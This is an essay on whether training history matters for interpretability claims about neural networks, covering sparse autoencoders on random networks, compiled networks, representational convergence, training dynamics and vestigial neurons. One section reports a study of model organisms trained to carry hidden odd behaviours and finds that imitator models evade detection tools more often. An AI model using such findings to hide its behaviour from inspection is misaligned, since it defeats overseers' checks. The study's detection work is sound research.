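Networks with random weights almost never do anything useful unless someone selects among them, so an interpretability method should give clearly different results for random and trained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

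| Version | Weights | Starting vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As training left them | Learned |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random, but always the same for the same token |
| Re-randomised except for token vectors | Random, as above | Learned |
| Initial | As they were before the first training step | Random, but always the same for the same token |
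| Control | As training left them | A new random vector each time the token occurs |

The researchers took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model label each one based on the text that activated it. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

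In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons, of single-layer transformers and of chess models, in which autoencoders did better on trained networks.

The control suggests an explanation. In every other version, a given token always starts with the same vector, so a feature can pick out that token even if the weights are random. In symbols, suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many possible features, most of them zero, and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

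Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network can make its inputs look even sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

The labelling scores also did not reflect a difference between the models' features. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned to compute, though they say that autoencoders may still find such things in trained models.

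The result counts against using these scores as evidence of learned computation, but not against ahistorical targets. A label such as "fires on the word 'bank'" can be true of a random network, but it describes only when the feature fires, not whether the network uses that information. A target that includes use distinguishes trained from random networks without mentioning training. The random networks predict text very badly with or without interventions on their activations, so they have no successful performance for a feature to explain.

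Comparing trained and random networks also can't show whether training history matters to what a network represents, because the two have different weights. To test that, we would need two networks with the same weights and different histories, but every test on the finished networks would give the same result for both.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which a probe could partly predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It recommends routinely checking whether a finding is stronger than the same method would produce on a randomised version of the network,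 not only whether it beats chance. Researchers can make such a version by scrambling a copy of the finished network, so the check needs no record of training. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings, which fitted algorithms to random networks, would have failed this check.

A related check randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed part of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. On activations from real language models, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be labelled, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of whether changing features had the intended effect, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

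Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They tested four types of autoencoder. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. So an autoencoder can describe activations well without finding the features that produced them. This is a problem for anyone who treats an autoencoder's features as the network's own, whatever theory of content they hold.

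Other tasks do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained autoencoder with a random set of 131,072 features on tasks such as matching terms across languages. The random features did worse than the network's raw activations on every task, even with the same weighting, and much worse than the trained autoencoder on the biomedical tasks. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, since 11 per cent of the random features never fired on the sample used to calibrate them. But it suggests that trained autoencoders find something useful, and that good labelling scores are too easy to achieve.

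### Weights written by a compiler

Some untrained networks work very well. Tracr (2023) is a compiler that translates a program into the weights of a transformer. The program fixes what every component does, so the network needs no training. Researchers can therefore check an interpretability method by comparing its results with the program. The small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the task with two pairs served a similar purpose.

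Networks compiled from a program have no training history, so claims about what they compute can't depend on one. Someone who lost the program could still find out which units carry out which step by intervening on the network. The program is very good evidence for a claim about the computation, but it doesn't make the claim true. A method that works on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one, because training doesn't necessarily keep each step in a separate place the way a programmer might.

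Claims about content are less straightforward, because compiled networks do have designers. Suppose a programmer building a circle detector means to weight shape at 0.7 and colour at 0.3, but swaps the numbers by mistake. Another programmer, building a red detector, types the same numbers on purpose. The two units are identical. Neither fires for a green circle, which we would naturally call a bug in the first unit but not in the second.

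Design is therefore another kind of history, a past fact about how the network came about. It can settle content more directly than the two teams' labels did, because each programmer intended something for this particular unit, while nobody on either team had decided what any unit should do. Shea distinguishes two ways design can matter. People can design a system to produce an outcome, which gives it a task function, or they can intend a state to stand for something, as when a programmer decides what an entry in a database means. Both rely on the designer's thoughts, so neither can explain where content comes from in the first place. That is a serious limitation for Shea's aims, but an engineer looking for a bug can take the programmer's thoughts for granted.

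A defender of historical content can say that compiled networks represent nothing until they have some history of use, but this is hard to accept for a network that performs its task as well as any trained one. She can instead count design alongside training, so that content depends on a network's origin in general. This seems better, but it gives up the idea that content requires training in particular. It also doesn't help with most units in trained networks, which no one designed individually.

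### Different training, similar results

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. If networks with different training histories ended up with much the same representations, the details of their training might seem not to matter.

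As Landau and Keren explain, the evidence comes from comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. If f(x) is the vector that a model produces for input x, a simple measure of the similarity between two inputs is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

The table of these values for all pairs of inputs is called a kernel, and two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels match. Suppose one network turns pictures of a cat, a dog and a car into (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and another turns them into (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Each picture gets a different vector in the two networks. But in both networks the similarity is 0.8 between cat and dog, 0.6 between dog and car, and 0 between cat and car, so the two are perfectly aligned.

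Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models became larger and scored better on standard tests. This held across different designs and even between models that handle different kinds of data, such as images and text.

In 2026 Gröger and colleagues argued that part of this increase was an artefact. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's group proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, so some apparent alignment should grow with size even if the models have nothing more in common. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though more modest, local similarities remained. They call their view Aristotelian, after Plato's pupil. As with the autoencoders on random networks, the first result looked stronger than it was because the comparison with chance was too lenient.

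Landau and Keren's own objection is that even perfect alignment wouldn't show what the models' states represent. A matching kernel shows only that two models treat the same inputs as similar. If both have a state that responds to cats and to foxes in snow, we can't tell from their agreement whether the response to foxes is an error. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They suggest studying what these structures do in particular tasks, including which components use them.

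Strong convergence would still help interpretability researchers. If capable models shared most of their internal structure, a finding about one would probably hold for others, and researchers could describe the shared structure without knowing how the models were trained. The tools for finding that structure would have to improve first, since Paulo and Belrose found large differences between autoencoders trained on a single model.

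But content could still depend on training history even if convergence let researchers predict the relevant parts of that history without checking them. A defender of historical content can say that the models all represent cats because they all learned from data about cats.

The two teams' networks have identical weights, so they have already converged completely, and their kernels match for any set of pictures. If the labellers' practice determines what a unit represents, one team's unit still misrepresents the green circle while the other's represents it correctly, and we could not tell which is which from any measure of alignment.

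## What does watching training reveal that the finished network does not?

The two teams' networks went through the same checkpoints, so watching their training wouldn't tell them apart. But the earliest checkpoint would show that the unit's preference for colour is left over from its random starting values, which the finished weights don't show.

AI researcher Naomi Saphra thinks interpretability researchers often go wrong because they ignore this sort of fact. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once thought a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to have a guest. People who don't consider how cuckoos evolved can easily miss that the bird is being tricked. Similarly, a researcher who looks only at a finished network may give a plausible but false explanation of what one of its parts is for.

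### Saphra's argument

Saphra describes several possible histories for a structure in a trained network. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use. It may also exist only because something else formed earlier, as complex eyes depended on simpler light sensing, or it may have competed with another useful structure.

In one of Saphra's examples, some language models give more similar representations to words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure, which suggests that the models group words by grammar. But closely linked words, such as "football" and "match", also often occur together, and this alone might explain the similarity. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing because some models learn short-range patterns first, and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar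 phrases. Here training history is evidence for a claim about the finished model. Someone without checkpoints could look for different evidence, for instance by comparing common and rare word pairs that have the same grammatical link.

Saphra also doubts that interventions on a finished network always show what it relies on. Deleting a component puts the network in a state that may never have occurred in training, and it may then fail for reasons that have little to do with what the component did. Suppose an early component adds 5 to a number and a later one subtracts 5. Together they have no effect, but deleting either one makes the result wrong by 5, so each looks important. We can still discover that they cancel out by deleting both from the finished network, and the checkpoints might help us choose which pair to try.

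She accepts that observing training isn't enough to support causal claims, which require interventions. She also accepts that some claims don't require observing training at all, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, or that some information remains accessible inside a model. Many claims about features are of this kind, so the concession is important. In practice, she proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints and see whether their explanation still makes sense.

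In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Researchers might find that a neuron activates before a model writes French, and that increasing its activation produces more French. She says that these findings don't explain why the model works as it does, and that we need to know why to predict its future behaviour. Her argument gives a reason to explain the neuron, but no reason to include its history in the claim that it promotes French.

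### Attention heads that follow grammar

Saphra also worked on *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which tested these ideas by changing how versions of BERT learned during training. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and some attention heads in the finished models specialise in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is "nests", one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues thought this was weak evidence that a model's grammatical ability depends on these heads, partly because, among models that differed only in random seed, those with more of this structure were no better at grammar.

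Researchers measured how closely the models' attention patterns matched a grammatical analysis at each checkpoint. The match improved abruptly as the loss began a steep drop that lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models got much better at picking out the grammatical sentence in a pair.

To find out whether the structure mattered, the researchers trained more models with an extra term in the loss:

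L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L₀ is the ordinary loss for predicting masked words, and γ sums the strongest attention between the two words in each grammatically linked pair. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention in training | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar test |
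|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This seems slightly too strong, since the models without it still scored 0.67 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, and the researchers accept that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what the structure provides. The penalty also stayed on throughout, so the third row doesn't show whether a model needs this attention to learn grammar or to use it.

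The timing experiments reveal more about learning. Models under constant suppression improved suddenly at around step 6,000, apparently by adopting another strategy. When the researchers ended the suppression well before that point, the grammatical structure still formed, and brief suppression made it form sooner and more strongly. When they ended it during the change of strategy, the models did worst on every measure. After longer suppression, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred. The small benefit of 3,000 steps of suppression was no longer significant after further training.

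These results help explain why the finished models have the structure and their grammatical ability, and they are evidence that the two are connected. But we can establish that a head attends from nouns to their adjectives by running sentences through the finished model, and the corresponding head would do the same in a model with the same internals that nobody had trained.

Two things that appear together in training need not depend on each other. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a study of small language models that had to distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads in the third layer came to attend more from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model got better at this. Trott and a colleague then disabled these heads at every checkpoint. Early on this made no difference,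 because the model hadn't yet learned to tell the meanings apart, but later it did more harm than disabling random heads. The model still kept some of its ability, though, and larger models had other heads that could do similar work. Trott calls causal history an "epistemic criterion", meaning that it is one kind of evidence that can justify a claim about a model.

### Following features between checkpoints

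It is harder to follow a direction in activation space than an attention head, because the direction can change from one checkpoint to the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that they trained on the activations from many checkpoints at once. If hₜ(x) is the vector of activations that checkpoint t produces for input x, the crosscoder approximates it as

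hₜ(x) ≈ bₜ + f₁(x)d₁,ₜ + f₂(x)d₂,ₜ + …

Each feature has one strength f for a given input, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate vector d at each checkpoint. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, its d shrinks almost to zero there, so the length of d shows roughly when the feature appears and disappears.

Ge and colleagues studied features at 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly at around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, after the models had learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, and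 a language model rated the complexity.

An autoencoder trained only on the last checkpoint can't show whether a feature dates from before training or formed during it. This matters because random networks also have features that are easy to label, as Heap and colleagues found. To test whether a feature dates from before training, we need an early checkpoint, because the claim is about the past. We don't need one to test whether a feature is active on the word "jump", which may be true of features of either origin.

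The crosscoder also shows how a feature's contribution to a task can change during training. To continue "The teachers near the desk", a model has to choose "are" rather than "is". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and three different features contributed most to the choice at different points in training. Researchers who examined only the final model would find the last arrangement but not the earlier ones. These are simple tasks in a single family of models, so we don't know how general the pattern is.

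If a direction's content depends on its history, we also need to know which earlier direction it came from. Ge and colleagues found that at around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. The set of inputs that activated each feature stayed the same, but this is an assumption built into the crosscoder, which gives each feature the same strength at every checkpoint. If a direction stayed the same while its use changed from tracking what people say to tracking what is true, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another appearing. So to trace a representation back through training, we must first decide whether to follow the direction or the inputs that activate it.

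### Training as a subject and as a tool

These studies use training in two ways, which Barez and colleagues cover in separate parts of their chapter on learning dynamics. In longitudinal analysis, researchers study training itself, for example how features form, settle and drift. Researchers also use learning dynamics as an interpretability tool, to find mechanisms or test what those mechanisms do. The two uses roughly correspond to explanation and evidence, so neither makes training part of the claim about what a network represents.

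In the 2026 position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, concentrate on the first use. They argue that a science of AI should treat models as snapshots of a process. They complain that most interpretability research examines what a model computes and not why it developed that computation. They want theories that let developers predict a model's properties before training ends, change course when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. For instance, partly trained checkpoints of a model are better predictors of which text it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

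Biderman and colleagues also argue that some claims about finished models are at the wrong level of detail. They cite a study that compared language models of different sizes and at different checkpoints. The general mechanism for a task stayed the same, but the neurons involved changed considerably. They conclude that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one model rather than a stable phenomenon. This is a good reason not to use such a neuron in a general theory of language models. But the claim could still be true of one model, and a company monitoring that model may need to know exactly which neuron to watch.

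They consider the reply that engineers can keep improving AI systems without any such theory. They agree that engineering has been very successful, but expect its fixes to generalise poorly unless somebody understands why the problems arose. This is plausible, and it gives researchers a strong reason to study training. But the argument is about the value of explanations, and even if the best theory of language models will be about training, we can still state what a direction in a particular model does without mentioning training.

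### How the training method affects what the tools find

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour. A method passes if it uncovers the behaviour by examining the model's internals. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether the results depend on how the models were made.

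The researchers trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, starting from two existing language models. The models stated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines whenever the subject was military. Of the seven training methods, one built the behaviour into the stage of ordinary training in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others. The other six added it afterwards, using pairs of better and worse answers, example conversations or invented documents, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points.

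They then tried four techniques:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, which should exaggerate the odd behaviour.
- The logit lens converts activations into the words that they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

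The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour, the technique and the starting model. Behaviours built into ordinary training were among the hardest to detect with oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated text had less predictable effects. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made detection harder in two, easier in two, and hardly changed it in four.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of altered ones. An investigator using the oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1 per cent in the altered models. The researchers suggest that the usual training data are stylistically unnatural and leave traces that the tools can find, while imitators learn from more ordinary-looking text. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, though they tested this only for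 the cake facts.

Oracles and the logit lens also generally worked better when the researchers compared a model's activations with those of the model it came from, at least where the results rose above background noise. Developers of a new model may not have a suitable earlier version to compare it with.

This study shows that a method can succeed on one model and fail on another that behaves similarly. But the models had different weights, so the study doesn't show that training history matters apart from its effects on the finished network. If somebody copied the weights of one of these models without repeating the training, the same tools with the same reference model would give the same results. The training method explains why the odd behaviour was easy or hard to find. It also helps us judge how far to trust a tool, because a tool that works on behaviours added after ordinary training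 may not work on those that arise during it.

A finding that compares a model with a reference model need not refer to the model's past. "Training gave this model a preference for Italian food" does refer to the past, but "this model's activations differ from that model's in a way that favours Italian dishes" only compares two files, and it would be true even if neither had come from the other. The study has limits, since the models were small, the behaviours were harmless, and some differences in behaviour remained after the matching.

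### Vestigial neurons

The strongest candidate for a claim that really depends on history is that a structure is vestigial. Nanda knew of no concrete case in 2023. The best evidence for one comes from image classifiers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons that respond much more to one class of picture than to others, such as cats. They measured this selectivity as

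(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training pictures). In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs to a lower, stable level, while the last layers stayed selective. The researchers disabled neurons, starting with the most selective, and measured the damage. In the early and middle layers, this did more harm during the first epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. They suspect that early in training, the network's later layers made crude decisions directly from class signals in earlier layers.

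Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty applied from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty applied from the end of the first epoch or later lowered it only slightly. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are left over from the start of training, when they were useful.

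Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks perform better if researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. Earlier work had found that reducing selectivity sometimes improved accuracy, but Ranadive and colleagues found that preventing it from the start did harm. Biderman and colleagues describe selectivity both as a vestigial remnant and as a side effect of training. These claims differ because a side effect may never have been useful. The evidence that selectivity is useful early in training supports only the claim that it is a vestigial remnant.

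"This neuron is vestigial" combines several claims, and we need different evidence for each.

| Claim | How to test it | Must an internal duplicate share it? |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds mainly to cats | Show pictures to the finished network | Yes |
| The finished network doesn't need it | Disable it and measure accuracy | Yes |
| An earlier version of the network did need it | Disable it at earlier checkpoints | No |
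| It is the same neuron that was needed then | Trace it between checkpoints | No |

The evidence that finished networks don't need selective neurons is only comparative. In the early and middle layers, disabling selective neurons did less harm than disabling random ones, but it may still have done some. The same was true in the first epochs, so selective neurons were never the most important ones in those layers. Penalizing selectivity late in training gives better evidence that a network can do without it, but the penalty leaves the neurons in place, and they may have other functions.

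The networks' need for selectivity early in training is also less certain than it first appears. A strong penalty might simply disrupt learning at a fragile time, and the weakest penalty Ranadive and colleagues tried made little difference. When they removed the penalty after a few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs. They say they don't know how early selectivity helps. They also report average selectivity for groups of layers, which doesn't show that the neurons selective at the end were the ones selective at the start. Selectivity as a whole is therefore plausibly vestigial in these layers, but they haven't shown this for any particular neuron.

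Language models may have similar remnants. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models rely less on induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) once they have memorised how to do particular tasks.

Even perfect evidence about a finished network couldn't show that one of its parts was vestigial. A small network might use a neuron to recognise cats early in training, before the neuron's outgoing weight shrinks to zero. A programmer who has never seen this network could, by coincidence, write another with exactly the same weights. Both neurons would respond to cats and neither would affect the output, but only the first would be vestigial. History is therefore part of what makes it true that a neuron is vestigial, just as it is when we call the shape-and-colour unit's preference for colour a leftover.

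Researchers can call a neuron vestigial without accepting a historical theory of content. A defender of such a theory might argue that they already accept that functions depend on history, because a part can lose its function only if it once had one. But they may mean only that the output of an earlier checkpoint depended on the neuron and the output of the last one doesn't, without claiming that training selected the neuron for anything. We can test each half of this on a single checkpoint without knowing what came before it. History matters only because the two checkpoints have to be stages of the same network, and the neuron has to be the same one in both.

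Calling the neuron vestigial doesn't settle what it represents either. If all of training counts, a follower of Dretske can say that the trained neuron still represents cats, because learning once recruited it to detect them. If only recent selection counts, the neuron has lost that function. By Harding's criteria, the neuron doesn't represent cats in either network, because neither network uses it. The checkpoints can show when the network stopped using the neuron, but that record is compatible with all three views.
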